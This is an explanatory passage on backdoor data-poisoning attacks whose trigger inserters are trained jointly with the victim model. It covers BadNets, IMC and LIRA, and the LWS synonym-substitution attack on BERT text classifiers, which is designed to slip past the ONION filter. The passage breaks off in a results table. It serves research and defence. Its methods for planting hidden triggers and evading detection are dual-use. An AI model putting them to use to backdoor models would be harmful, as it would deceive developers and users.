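# Learnable trigger inserters trained jointly with a victim model in data-poisoning attacks

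## How backdoor poisoning works and what a trigger inserter does

A backdoor attack trains a hidden behaviour into a machine-learning model. The model works normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input carries a particular change, called the trigger, it returns the output the attacker chose. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) first demonstrated the attack on deep neural networks. One backdoored model detected ordinary traffic signs about as well as a model trained without the backdoor, but classified a stop sign with a small yellow sticker as a speed-limit sign.

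Every backdoor poisoning attack uses a function called a trigger inserter, written $g$, to put the trigger into an input. Given a clean input $x$, it returns $g(x)$, the same input with the trigger added. In most early attacks, the attacker fixed $g$ before training, for example to paste a yellow square onto an image or add a particular word to a text. In a later family of attacks, $g$ has its own parameters, which are trained along with the victim model. The trigger's form is learned from that model's errors. Both kinds of attack use the same basic procedure to poison the training set.

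### Training and poisoning a classifier

A classifier maps each input to one label from a fixed list: a film review to "positive" or "negative", say, or a photograph to one of ten kinds of object. Its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the parameters $\theta$. To set them, the developer collects $n$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$, each an input with its correct label, and picks a loss function $\mathcal{L}$, which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss:

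$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{\mathcal{L}(\theta; x_1, y_1) + \mathcal{L}(\theta; x_2, y_2) + \cdots + \mathcal{L}(\theta; x_n, y_n)}{n}$$

The search takes many small steps. At each step, the computer takes a few examples, works out which way each parameter would have to move to lower their loss (the gradient), and shifts all the parameters slightly in that direction. Examples that the model gets wrong affect these steps most. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) uses this to explain why some poisoned examples have a lasting effect on a model and others have almost none.

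The developer then measures accuracy on test examples held back from training. If the score is satisfactory, the developer assumes the model will do well on other data too and deploys it, as *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes. A backdoored model can pass this check because none of the test examples contains the trigger.

Poisoning in its basic form alters the examples and leaves the rest of the procedure alone. In the notation of Qi, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Turn the Combination Lock*, the attacker splits the training set $D$ into a clean part $D_c$ and a part $D_p$ for poisoning. Each input in $D_p$ passes through the inserter and receives the target label $y_t$, the output that the attacker wants, so $(x_i, y_i)$ becomes $(g(x_i), y_t)$. The victim model $f$ trains on both parts together. If the attack works, the resulting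 model $f^*$ behaves as follows on a new input $x$ whose true label is $y$:

$$f^*(x) = y, \qquad f^*(g(x)) = y_t$$

Suppose the target label is "positive" and $g$ adds the meaningless word "cf" to a film review. The model learns to tell praise from complaint from the clean part of the training set. The poisoned part contains scathing reviews that include "cf" and are labeled "positive", and the model can only predict those labels by attending to "cf". An easy way to lower the loss on both parts is to predict "positive" whenever "cf" appears and otherwise classify the review by its sentiment.

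A single network can learn both its intended task and the backdoor. Gu and colleagues start from a thought experiment in which one network does the intended task, a second detects the trigger, and a final stage lets the second override the first. An attacker who must keep to the user's architecture cannot add a second network, so training has to fit the detector into the weights of the first. Gu and colleagues saw signs of this in their digit classifier, where some first-layer filters respond to the trigger pattern. They found no such filters in the traffic-sign model, but some groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger sticker was in the picture.

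In a backdoor attack, the attacker must alter both the training data and the input the model receives when it is used. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) uses this to distinguish backdoors from training-only poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts only the training data. With adversarial examples, the attacker does not tamper with the model or its training data, and instead searches for a change to the input that fools the model.

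### How researchers measure an attack

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker alters. Clean accuracy is the victim model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger, and a successful attack keeps it close to the accuracy of an honestly trained model. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the target label. Turner and colleagues define it over inputs that do not belong to the target class to begin with:

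$$\text{ASR} = \Pr\left[f^*(g(x)) = y_t \mid y \neq y_t\right]$$

If an attacker adds the trigger to 1,000 test inputs from other classes and the model assigns 970 of them to the target class, the ASR is 97%. The condition $y \neq y_t$ excludes inputs that already belong to the target class. If the test set also held 1,000 of those, a trigger with no effect would still seem to succeed about half the time.

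Even with the condition, the floor is slightly above zero because every classifier makes mistakes. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) inserted their trigger words into negative film reviews, and an unpoisoned model classified 4.2% of the reviews as positive.

An ASR is also hard to interpret without the poisoning rate. For their digit classifier, Gu and colleagues found that poisoning a larger share of the images lowered the error on triggered images but raised it on clean ones. Attackers therefore tune the rate, and reported rates vary widely. In *Hidden Killer*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2021) raised the rate for as long as the ASR improved and clean accuracy fell by less than two points, and ended at 20% to 30% of the training set. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017)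 needed about 50 poisoned photographs among some 600,000, or fewer than one in 10,000, to pass 90% ASR on a face-recognition model. The tasks and triggers differ too much to compare the two results directly.

### Triggers that follow a fixed rule

The simplest rule is to change a small patch of pixels. For digit images, Gu and colleagues brightened a single pixel or a small pattern of pixels in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the originals. For traffic signs, they added a yellow square or an image of a bomb or a flower, each about the size of a sticky note. With each trigger, the backdoored model classified more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs.

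Chen and colleagues spread the trigger over the whole picture by mixing each photograph $x$ with a fixed image $k$, such as a cartoon or random noise, to produce $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$. A small $\alpha$ makes the blend hard to see in the training data, and the attacker can use a larger one later to activate the backdoor reliably.

A warping trigger moves an image's pixels without adding anything to the image. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) draws random displacements on a coarse grid, interpolates them into a smooth distortion field, and applies the same field to every image. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the attack achieved 94.15% clean accuracy and a 99.55% attack success rate (ASR).

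In text, the usual counterpart of the pixel patch is a rare token. Kurita and colleagues insert strings such as "cf", "mn" and "bb" at random places. They choose rare strings so that ordinary text seldom sets off the backdoor and later training seldom overwrites it. Their method, RIPPLES, optimises the model's weights so that the backdoor survives when a user trains the model further, but it doesn't change the trigger words the attacker picked.

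*Hidden Killer* (Qi et al.) uses a sentence template as the trigger instead of a word. A paraphrasing network rewrites each chosen sentence so that it opens with a subordinate clause. Of the twenty templates considered, this one was the rarest in the training data. For example, "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" becomes "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure".

A fixed rule can make a different visible change to each input. The paraphrases all differ in wording, and a neural network with learned parameters writes them. The trigger is still fixed because the attacker chose the template and the network beforehand, and no signal from the victim model alters either. *Backdoor Learning*, a survey of the field by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), formally defines a non-optimised attack as one with exactly one candidate trigger and an optimised attack as one that searches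 among several.

Fixed rules are vulnerable because a defender can look for whatever keeps recurring or does not fit. A defence called ONION deletes words that a language model scores as out of place, and Qi and colleagues report in *Turn the Combination Lock* that it cut the ASR of RIPPLES on film reviews from 100% to 17.8%. The warp and the template were attempts to evade such checks while keeping the rule fixed. Fixed-rule attacks are still used to test defences. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) evaluates a defence on rare tokens, a fixed phrase and the sentence template, with the trigger in 10% of the training samples outside the target class.

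### Dirty and clean labels

In all five attacks as described so far, the attacker overwrites the labels. For example, the attacker adds a small patch to the corner of a frog picture and labels it "bird". This is dirty-label poisoning, and anyone who looks at the example can see that the label is wrong, however subtle the trigger is. Turner and colleagues show that finding such examples takes little effort. They poisoned 100 images out of 50,000, trained a separate classifier on 1,024 trusted examples, and ranked the whole set by that classifier's loss. About 20 of the poisoned images were among the 300 with the highest loss, and several were plainly mislabelled.

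A clean-label attack changes inputs but leaves their labels correct. This helps hide the attack and suits an attacker who cannot change labels, a restriction that NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists as a separate dimension of attacker capability. The simplest method, putting the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, works poorly. When Turner and colleagues tried it with a corner patch, ASR passed 50% for only one class, even at 25% poisoning. The model can recognise a bird from its shape and feathers, so it can learn the correct label without using the patch.

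Their remedy is to make the poisoned images harder to classify. They blend each one slightly towards another class with an image-generating network, or add a small perturbation that raises the loss of a separately trained classifier, and only then apply the trigger. The picture still looks like a bird to a person, but the model is more likely to rely on the patch to classify it. The trigger in these experiments is a fixed pattern, and the method optimises the image underneath it. This differs from methods in which $g$ itself learns the trigger.

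### What the attacker controls

Published attacks assume very different degrees of access to the victim, and three levels cover most of them.

At the highest level of control, the attacker trains the model and hands it over. Gu and colleagues consider a user who sends a network architecture and a dataset to a contractor, gets parameters back, and accepts them if accuracy on a private validation set is high enough. The contractor can alter the data, the learning rate or the loss, or write parameters by hand. Nguyen and Tran assume the same degree of control. *SoK* (2025) notes that an attacker can instead train a model on private data and release it for public use.

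At the middle level, the attacker supplies data and knows what kind of model will train on it. Turner and colleagues assume the attacker fully knows the architecture and training procedure and has access to similar data, but cannot access the training run. They consider this realistic because most developers use the same few architectures and training methods.

At the lowest level of access, the attacker controls only training data. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training set, such as an insider on a data-collection team who slips in a few dozen photographs. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), the attacker posts a poisoned dataset on a public repository such as GitHub or Hugging Face and waits for someone to train on it.

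Li and colleagues point out that defenders have less control when attackers have more. A user who downloads a dataset can filter it and choose how to train on it. A user who downloads a model can only test, repair or further train it, or screen its inputs. They add that an attack designed for little access also works with more. The reverse does not hold, which matters a good deal for learned triggers.

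Strictly, joint training updates $g$ and the victim model together, either in the same steps or in alternating ones. To improve $g$, the attacker has to pass $g(x)$ through the current victim model, compute the loss, and backpropagate the gradient to the inserter's parameters. Only someone running the victim's training can do this, so joint training requires the highest level of access. An attacker who uploads a dataset has to fix every trigger in it before the victim's training begins. "Data poisoning" describes joint training only loosely, because the attacker keeps changing the poisoned examples during training and delivers a model rather than a dataset. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) uses a better term, "model-supply" attacks, and distinguishes these from attacks that inject samples into a training set someone else will use. An attacker without such access can still train an inserter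 against a surrogate model that stands in for the victim, and hope that the trigger also works on the victim.

Learning $g$ also takes more computation. Cinà and colleagues note that an inserter that generates a separate, invisible trigger for each image must first solve a demanding optimisation problem, whereas a preset patch needs almost no computation and stays practical for an attacker short of time or computing power. Fixed rules already reach near-perfect success rates when there is no defence, which leaves little room for a learned $g$ to improve on them in that setting.

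## Why the trigger and the model are optimised together

Learning the trigger can reduce an attack's drawbacks even where it cannot raise the success rate. A strong trigger is easy to see, and a heavily altered model makes mistakes on ordinary inputs. In November 2019, Pang and colleagues put both drawbacks into one optimisation problem and proposed input-model co-optimisation (IMC) to solve it. Later attacks with learned trigger inserters minimise variants of the same objective.

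### The joint objective

Take an input $x$ that the attacker wants the model to assign to the target label $y_t$. The attacker can add a change $r$ to the input, and can also move the model's weights from their clean values to new values $\theta$. IMC looks for the pair $(r, \theta)$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta; x + r, y_t) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_f(r) \;+\; \nu\,\mathcal{L}_s(\theta)$$

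The first term, the attack loss, is the usual training loss computed on the changed input with the target label in place of the true one. It falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the target label.

The fidelity loss, $\mathcal{L}_f$, measures how much the input has changed. Depending on the attack algorithm, Pang and colleagues use either the largest change to any pixel value or the Euclidean length of the whole change. Both only roughly approximate what a person would notice. For example, a slight warp alters many pixel values along edges but may still go unnoticed.

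The specificity loss, $\mathcal{L}_s$, measures the damage to other inputs as the share of a reference set that the altered model classifies differently from the clean one. If 30 of 1,000 reference images are classified differently, the loss is 0.03. This share has no useful gradient, so an attacker who trains by gradient descent needs a smooth substitute, such as the ordinary loss on clean training examples.

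The weights $\lambda$ and $\nu$ balance the two penalties. A large $\lambda$ favours a faint trigger, so the attack relies mostly on changing the model. A large $\nu$ limits the damage to the model, so the trigger must change the input more. If the attacker leaves the model alone and searches only for $r$, the result is an ordinary adversarial example. Fixing $r$ beforehand and training only $\theta$ gives backdoor training with a fixed-rule trigger.

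Optimising the trigger or the model alone cannot beat the best joint solution, because the joint search includes every solution available to either. The size of the advantage depends on how each side's changes are penalised. Suppose that changing the model's answer takes a total push of 1, which the input and the model can share. If each side's penalty equals its push, every split has a total penalty of 1 and sharing gains nothing. If each side's penalty is the square of its push, an even split has a total penalty of $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$, half that of either side acting alone. The case for joint optimisation therefore depends on at least one penalty rising more than proportionally with the push.

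A backdoor trigger has to work on many inputs, so Pang and colleagues average the attack loss over a set of inputs. They also replace the separate change $r$ for each input with one shared pattern, stamped onto every image through a mask that sets its area and opacity. With a trigger inserter, $g_\phi(x)$ replaces $x + r$, where $\phi$ are the inserter's parameters, and the attacker searches over $\phi$ and $\theta$.

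### Alternating between the input and the model

IMC starts from a clean input and a clean model and repeats two steps. The input step keeps the model fixed and searches for the change to the input that most lowers the attack loss. The model step keeps the new input fixed and searches for the change to the weights that lowers the loss further. Pang and colleagues build these steps from existing attacks. In one version, the input step shifts every pixel value slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then limits the total change to the permitted size. The model step retrains the network on poisoned examples made to resemble the new input.

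Because the best input change depends on the weights, alternating between input and model steps means that each model step makes the last input step out of date. Pang and colleagues partly address this problem in Proposition 1, which they prove for a version of the problem that replaces the penalties $\lambda$ and $\nu$ with hard limits on both changes. They show that if $r^*$ is the best permitted input change for the current weights, the gradient computed at $r^*$ gives a direction for the weights that reduces the lowest loss any permitted input change can achieve.

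A small enough step in that direction lowers the loss at $r^*$. Since $r^*$ is still a permitted change after the step, the best change under the new weights does at least as well as $r^*$. The attacker therefore never has to calculate how the best input change shifts with the weights.

The proposition guarantees only that each step makes progress, so the search can still settle in a local minimum and miss the best pair. It also assumes that the input step finds the exact minimum. In the version just described, the input step makes only one small shift per round, and the model step is a round of retraining rather than a pure gradient step. For networks of realistic size, the proposition gives a reason to alternate the two steps, but experiments have to show that doing so works.

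### Bilevel optimisation

Many papers on learned triggers write the joint problem in nested form. In bilevel optimisation, one set of parameters must be the solution of a second problem inside the first. Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021), in *LIRA*, an image attack that learns a faint noise pattern for each picture, state theirs in this way:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \sum_i \Big[\alpha\,\mathcal{L}(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}(\theta; g_{\phi^*(\theta)}(x_i), y_t)\Big]$$

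$$\text{where}\quad \phi^*(\theta) = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \sum_i \mathcal{L}(\theta; g_\phi(x_i), y_t)$$

A limit on the difference between $g_\phi(x)$ and $x$ replaces the penalty $\lambda\mathcal{L}_f$. The upper level trains the model on clean and triggered inputs, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ (both 0.5 in the experiments) setting the balance. The lower level finds the best inserter for whatever model the upper level produces, written $\phi^*(\theta)$ because it depends on the model.

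This nested problem has the same solution as minimising over $\theta$ and $\phi$ at once, because the clean loss does not depend on $\phi$ and the triggered loss in the upper level is the same quantity that the lower level minimises. It is therefore equivalent to IMC's joint minimisation, and alternating updates suit it for the reason given in Proposition 1.

Nesting matters when the two levels have different objectives. *HeteroHBA* (2025), an attack on models that classify the nodes of a graph, puts the trigger generator in the upper level and a surrogate model in the lower one. The lower level trains the surrogate on the poisoned graph to imitate how the victim will learn from it. The upper level then holds the surrogate fixed and adjusts the generator so that its triggers produce the target label on a wider set of nodes. The generator therefore affects the outcome both during training,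 through the poisoned data, and afterwards, through the triggers applied to the finished model.

An exact gradient would have to account for the second route, which takes a lot of computation. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) explains the difficulty for an attack on reinforcement learning, in which the victim learns a policy from training data the attacker has altered. By the chain rule, the attacker needs the derivative of the victim's trained parameters with respect to the poisoned data. Calculating it requires solving systems of linear equations that involve the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the training objective. For a model with a million parameters, that matrix has a trillion entries. Holding the surrogate fixed during the generator's update avoids this calculation, but the update then ignores how the new triggers would have changed the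 surrogate's training.

Optimising the trigger once and then training the model takes less computation than updating them together, but the trigger may not suit the trained model. *PASTA* (2026), an attack on vision transformers, tries to match its trigger to the parts of an image that the model attends to. A trigger optimised against the initial weights reflects where the initial model attends, so it no longer fits once training changes those weights. Updating the two together is meant to produce a trigger that suits the finished model.

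Doan and colleagues found that alternating rapidly between updates to the inserter and the classifier can slow training or leave it in a poor local minimum, for instance when the attack loss drops to almost nothing and the classifier then improves only slowly on clean images. They compare the process to training generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fakes and another is trained to detect them. The comparison fits the instability better than the objective, because those two networks have opposing objectives, whereas LIRA's inserter and classifier are both trained to lower the same attack loss. The conflict in LIRA is between lowering that loss and the classifier's other task of handling clean images correctly.

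### What joint optimisation gains

Pang and colleagues measured the gain in two ways. Both experiments compare changing the input alone, changing the model alone, and changing both.

The first experiment held the attack's strength constant and measured the input distortion and model damage that the attack required. It used 1,000 randomly chosen test images, gave each a random target label, and required the model to reach a confidence of 0.5 or 0.9 in that label. The remaining test images were used to measure damage to the model. Varying $\lambda$ and $\nu$ showed how much the attacker could reduce input distortion by accepting some damage to the model. Both quantities were reported as fractions of what the corresponding single-sided attack needs, so a one-for-one exchange would give fractions that add up to 1.

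Pang and colleagues found that changing the input and the model together can require much less of each change than making either one alone, an effect they call mutual reinforcement. In one pairing of attacks on CIFAR-10 at a confidence of 0.9, accepting 20% of the damage done by a model-only attack cut the necessary input distortion by about 82%. The effect appeared at both confidence levels, on CIFAR-10 and on a task of telling dogs from fish, though its strength depended on which attacks were combined.

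The second experiment fixed the permitted losses and measured how much confidence in the target label the attacker could reach. In a skin-lesion classification task with small losses allowed for both the input and the model, average confidence reached about 0.25 when only the input was changed, about 0.4 when only the model was changed, and above 0.8 when both were changed. On CIFAR-10, with one pair of loss limits, confidence reached 0.80 with the input alone, 0.61 with the model alone, and nearly 1 with both.

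These figures are striking but weaker evidence than the exchange rates. The joint attacker uses two allowances where each rival uses one, so some gain was certain. The fact that 0.8 exceeds the sum of 0.25 and 0.4 does not prove much either, because confidence does not rise linearly. Suppose that the model starts with 5% confidence in the target label and that the two changes act independently, each multiplying the odds by a constant factor. Changes that reach 25% and 40% on their own would then reach 81% together without reinforcing each other. The first experiment avoids this ambiguity by holding the confidence fixed.

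### The spherical-cap argument

Pang and colleagues explain the favourable trade-off using the decision boundary, the surface that separates inputs the model assigns to different classes. They consider two classes and an input at distance $h$ from the boundary, on the side the attacker doesn't want. An adversarial-example attack moves the input across that distance. A model-only attack leaves the input unchanged and bends the boundary outwards past it.

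A network cannot bend its boundary into an arbitrarily thin spike. Pang and colleagues therefore model the bulge as a spherical cap, the piece a flat cut slices off a sphere. The cap has height $h$, and the radius $\rho$ of the sphere reflects how sharply the network can curve its boundary. Every other input inside the cap also changes class. If inputs are spread evenly through this small region, the damage is proportional to the cap's volume.

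Now let the attacker move the input a fraction $z$ of the way to the boundary. The cap only has to be $(1-z)h$ high. Lowering a cap also makes its base narrower, so its volume shrinks much faster than its height. In $d$ dimensions, a shallow cap of height $h$ has a base of radius about $\sqrt{2\rho h}$. The size of the base grows as that radius to the power $d-1$, which is $h^{(d-1)/2}$ up to a constant. Multiplying by the height gives

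$$\text{volume} \;\propto\; h^{(d-1)/2} \times h \;=\; h^{(d+1)/2}$$

With $d = 10$, the exponent is 5.5. If the attacker moves the input 20% of the way to the boundary, the cap needs only 80% of its original height, so its volume falls to $0.8^{5.5}$, or about 29%, of the original. The attacker therefore reduces the damage to the model by about 71% using a fifth of the distortion needed for an input-only attack.

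Ten dimensions is far fewer than a real image has. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and with $d = 3{,}072$ the same formula implies that moving the input by 1% of the distance would remove practically all the damage. The experiments show nothing so extreme. Fitting the shallow-cap formula to the CIFAR-10 exchange above, where about 18% of the distortion went with 20% of the damage, gives a $d$ of about 15. The cap argument therefore gets the direction and general shape of the effect right, but $d$ cannot be interpreted as the number of pixel values.

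If this argument is right, the effect should be stronger in simpler models. A simpler model can only curve its decision boundary gently, so moving the boundary far enough to change the classification of one input also changes it for more of the inputs nearby. Pang and colleagues compared two networks of the same design but different depth on CIFAR-10. Accepting 10% of the model-only damage cut the distortion by 50% for the shallower network and by 39% for the deeper one. They describe the relation as weak, and two networks per task are too few to establish it.

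### From one input to many

The cap argument relies on the strong assumptions that the boundary near the input is flat before the attack and that the surrounding inputs are evenly spread. Most importantly, it covers only one input at a time. A backdoor trigger must move many inputs across the boundary, including test images the attacker has never seen. These inputs start at different distances and in different directions from the boundary, so one small bulge in it cannot reach them all.

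Even spacing is the assumption that fits backdoors least well. Many fixed-rule triggers work because they move inputs to regions where clean data hardly ever occur, as with the bright corner pixel that Gu and colleagues added to digit images. A model can assign everything in such a region to the target label with almost no loss of clean accuracy. In these cases, an attacker has much less to gain by optimising the trigger.

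Only one experiment by Pang and colleagues directly concerns a shared trigger, and its results fit this interpretation. They started with a watermark from an earlier method, in which the attacker chose the shape and the method calculated the pixel values before changing the model. They then optimised the pattern together with the model's weights. Across four combinations of size and opacity on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate rose by two to four percentage points and clean accuracy by one to four. Both gains are small compared with the savings for single inputs.

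An inserter that computes a different change for each input is closer to the setting of the cap argument, because it can use each image's position relative to the boundary. But it must do this for every input with one set of parameters and one victim model, and no theorem in this work shows that the large savings for single inputs carry over to that case.

### Joint attacks from 2019 to 2021

Pang and colleagues optimised the trigger's pixel values directly. Salem, Wen and colleagues then trained a network to produce triggers. Their backdoor generating network, introduced in *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (March 2020), turns a list of random numbers into a small patch. In each round of training, the attacker computes the victim model's loss on clean images, generates a batch of patches, pastes them at random places on images, and computes the loss on the patched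 images with the target label. The attacker then updates the victim model using the sum of the two losses, and the generator using only the second.

Salem and colleagues also tested patches of pure random noise, which serve as a control because they involve no learning. These too activated the backdoor 100% of the time. On CIFAR-10 with one target label, random patches lowered clean accuracy by less than two points, while the trained generator kept it at the clean model's 92.4%. Joint training therefore improved clean accuracy slightly but did not raise the success rate. It also did not produce varied patches by itself. On handwritten digits, the generator's patches looked nearly identical until Salem and colleagues added more randomness to the network, because nothing in the loss favoured variety.

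In October 2020, Nguyen and Tran published *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, which trains a generator that takes the image as input and adds a loss term that rewards different triggers for different images. A single combined loss updates the generator and the classifier in the same step. In June 2021, Qi and colleagues extended joint learning to text in *Turn the Combination Lock*. Their method, LWS, learns which words to replace with synonyms.

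In LIRA, a 2021 computer-vision conference paper, Doan and colleagues write that existing attacks choose the trigger function before training the classifier and keep it fixed throughout. That would make LIRA the first attack to learn both the trigger function and the classifier, which is doubtful, because the attacks of November 2019, March 2020 and October 2020 all update the trigger while the model changes. *Deep Learning Backdoors*, a survey from July 2020, had already described Salem and colleagues' generator as trained jointly with the backdoored model.

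*Supplementary Materials for LIRA* (Doan, Lao and colleagues, 2021) does not settle the matter. It compares LIRA with Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack, which uses a fixed patch, and with DeepConfuse, which plants no backdoor but learns to add noise to a dataset so that any classifier trained on it performs badly. Joint attacks existed before LIRA, which adds an inserter that computes noise from each image under a strict limit on how much any pixel value can change.

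## Learning which words to replace in a text

An attacker can learn an image trigger in small steps because each pixel value can change slightly and the loss changes smoothly with it. A text inserter has to choose between whole words, such as "dumb" and "stupid", with nothing in between, and that choice has no useful gradient. LWS, an attack by Qi and colleagues that learns which words to replace with synonyms, therefore trains on weighted mixtures of words and switches to real words afterwards.

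LWS stands for "learnable combination of word substitution". Qi and colleagues compare the attack to a combination lock on which every word of the text is a dial. The trigger inserter chooses the replacement words, and the victim model learns to respond to the resulting combination. The trigger is this combination rather than any single replacement word, and the replacements vary from one text to the next.

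### Candidates and scores

LWS first lists possible substitutes for each word in a text it is going to poison. Qi and colleagues take them from HowNet, a dictionary whose compilers labelled more than 100,000 English and Chinese words by hand with sememes, the smallest units of meaning. One word can substitute for another if both have the same sememes and are the same part of speech. LWS puts the substitute into the same grammatical form as the original, so that a plural replaces a plural. Training uses at most five possible substitutes per word.

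The inserter then gives every candidate a probability. Let $\mathbf{w}_j$ be the embedding of the word at position $j$, meaning the list of numbers that represents the word inside a language model. Let $\mathbf{s}_0, \mathbf{s}_1, \ldots, \mathbf{s}_m$ be the embeddings of the words allowed at that position, where $\mathbf{s}_0 = \mathbf{w}_j$ is the original word. The probability of choosing word $k$ is

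$$p_{j,k} = \frac{e^{(\mathbf{s}_k - \mathbf{w}_j)\cdot \mathbf{q}_j}}{\sum_{l=0}^{m} e^{(\mathbf{s}_l - \mathbf{w}_j)\cdot \mathbf{q}_j}}$$

The inserter learns a vector $\mathbf{q}_j$ for each position $j$. A candidate scores highly if its embedding differs from the original word's in the direction of $\mathbf{q}_j$. The original word always scores 0, because it does not differ from itself.

Suppose the original word is "dumb", the candidates are "stupid" and "foolish", and the three scores are 0, 1 and 0.5. Their exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 1.65, which add up to 5.37. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 0.19 for "dumb", 0.51 for "stupid" and 0.31 for "foolish". The inserter draws one of the three at random with these probabilities, so it leaves the word alone about one time in five. It chooses the word at every other position in the same way.

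### Passing gradients through a choice

To improve $\mathbf{q}_j$, the attacker needs to know how a small change in it would affect the victim model's loss. Suppose the draw produces "foolish". A slightly different $\mathbf{q}_j$ would almost always have produced "foolish" too, so the loss stays the same and the gradient is zero. Occasionally the change switches the draw to another word and the loss jumps, which also gives no usable gradient for training.

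LWS takes its solution from *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016), which builds on an older way of making a random choice. The older method adds a separate random number $G$, drawn from the Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each option's probability, then picks the option with the largest total. Each option is picked with exactly its original probability, and all the randomness comes from the added numbers, which do not depend on $\mathbf{q}_j$.

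Picking the largest total is still an abrupt step, so Jang and colleagues replace it with a smooth one that gives every option a weight:

$$p^*_{j,k} = \frac{e^{(\log p_{j,k} + G_k)/\tau}}{\sum_{l=0}^{m} e^{(\log p_{j,l} + G_l)/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour the option with the highest total. Suppose the Gumbel draws in the example are 0.2, -0.3 and 0.9. The logarithms of the probabilities differ from the scores only by a constant that cancels out, so the draws can be added directly to the scores. The totals are 0.2 for "dumb", 0.7 for "stupid" and 1.4 for "foolish". "Foolish" has the highest total, although "stupid" was more likely before the draws. At a temperature of 1, the weights are 0.17, 0.28 and 0.56. At 0.1, the gaps between the totals are multiplied by ten, and "foolish" gets 99.9% of the weight.

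A low temperature brings the weights closer to a choice of a single word but makes training less steady. At a temperature of 1, a small increase in the score of "foolish" raises its weight by about a quarter as much. At 0.1, the weight rises by less than a hundredth as much, because "foolish" already has nearly all the weight. But if two words had tied for the lead at 0.1, the weight would have risen two and a half times as much as the score. Most draws would therefore barely change the inserter, while a few would change it a lot. Jang and colleagues usually start at a high temperature and lower it during training, stopping short of zero.

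### Blended words in training, real words in use

LWS uses the weights to mix the embeddings:

$$\mathbf{w}^*_j = \sum_{k=0}^{m} p^*_{j,k}\,\mathbf{s}_k$$

At a temperature of 1, the victim model receives an embedding that is 17% "dumb", 28% "stupid" and 56% "foolish". No word has this embedding, but the model can process it because after the first layer it works only with lists of numbers. Qi and colleagues call a text made of such blends "pseudo-poisoned".

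During training, LWS feeds the victim model a blend of candidate words, but when the attacker uses the backdoor, the inserter has to output an actual word, such as "foolish" or "stupid". The victim model was never trained on input in exactly that form. It may have learned to give the target label to points between words and respond more weakly to the words themselves. A low temperature reduces this mismatch. So does a variant that Jang and colleagues call straight-through, which feeds the model a single chosen word and uses the smooth weights only to compute the gradient, though the gradient then no longer matches the input that produced the loss.

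The gap seems to have done little harm to LWS, whose success rates on real test sentences are close to 100%. This is probably because every blend lies among the few words allowed at its position. *Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (2025) describes a looser design, in which the attacker adds one trainable embedding to every poisoned input of a large language model and optimises it together with the model. The embedding doesn't have to match an existing word, so after training the attacker has to decode it into vocabulary tokens and then build a new poisoned dataset with those tokens.

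### The shared loss

LWS trains the inserter and the victim model on the sum of two losses. With $D_c$ for the clean examples, $D_p$ for those the attacker poisons, and $\hat{x}^*$ for the blended version of a text $x$, the sum is

$$\sum_{x \in D_c} \mathcal{L}(x) + \sum_{x \in D_p} \mathcal{L}(\hat{x}^*)$$

The loss on blended texts uses the target label, and only this second sum depends on the inserter's parameters.

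Unlike the objective of Pang and colleagues, this one has no fidelity term, so it does not reward the inserter for leaving a word alone or for choosing a natural substitute. If replacing one more word lowers the attack loss even slightly, training favours the replacement. Only the candidate lists keep the poisoned text close to the original.

Qi and colleagues first train the victim model on clean examples for five passes, so the inserter's first gradients come from a model that can already do its ordinary task. They then train the model and inserter together for 20 passes, with 10% of the examples poisoned. On four graphics cards, the whole procedure took about six hours for BERT-base, a widely used pretrained language model, and eight for BERT-large.

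### Results with and without a filter

Qi and colleagues tested LWS on three classification tasks: detecting offensive texts (OLID), judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative (SST-2), and sorting news items into four topics (AG's News). The target labels were "not offensive", "positive" and "world".

They compared LWS with two fixed rules. RIPPLES inserted one to three tokens per text. Rule-based word substitution (RWS) uses the same candidate lists as LWS but always picks the candidate that occurs least often in the dataset.

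They also ran each attack against ONION, a filter that Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, had proposed against inserted words. It relies on perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. Ordinary sentences have low perplexity, and a stray "cf" raises it. As *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) explains, ONION computes the perplexity $p_0$ of the whole text, removes the $i$-th word, computes the new perplexity $p_i$, and gives the word the suspicion score

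$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

If a sentence has a perplexity of 400 and removing "cf" lowers it to 150, "cf" scores 250. ONION deletes words that score above a threshold and passes the rest of the text to the classifier. For LWS, Qi and colleagues chose the threshold so that filtering would lower clean accuracy by less than two points.

The results with BERT-base, in percent, were:

| Dataset | Attack | Clean accuracy | ASR | ASR after ONION |
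|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLID | None | 82.9 | – | – |
| | RIPPLES | 83.3 | 100 | 79.6 |
| | RWS | 80.6 | 68.4 | 64.1 |
| | LWS | 82.9 | 97.1 | 92.6 |
| SST-2 | None | 90.3 | – | – |
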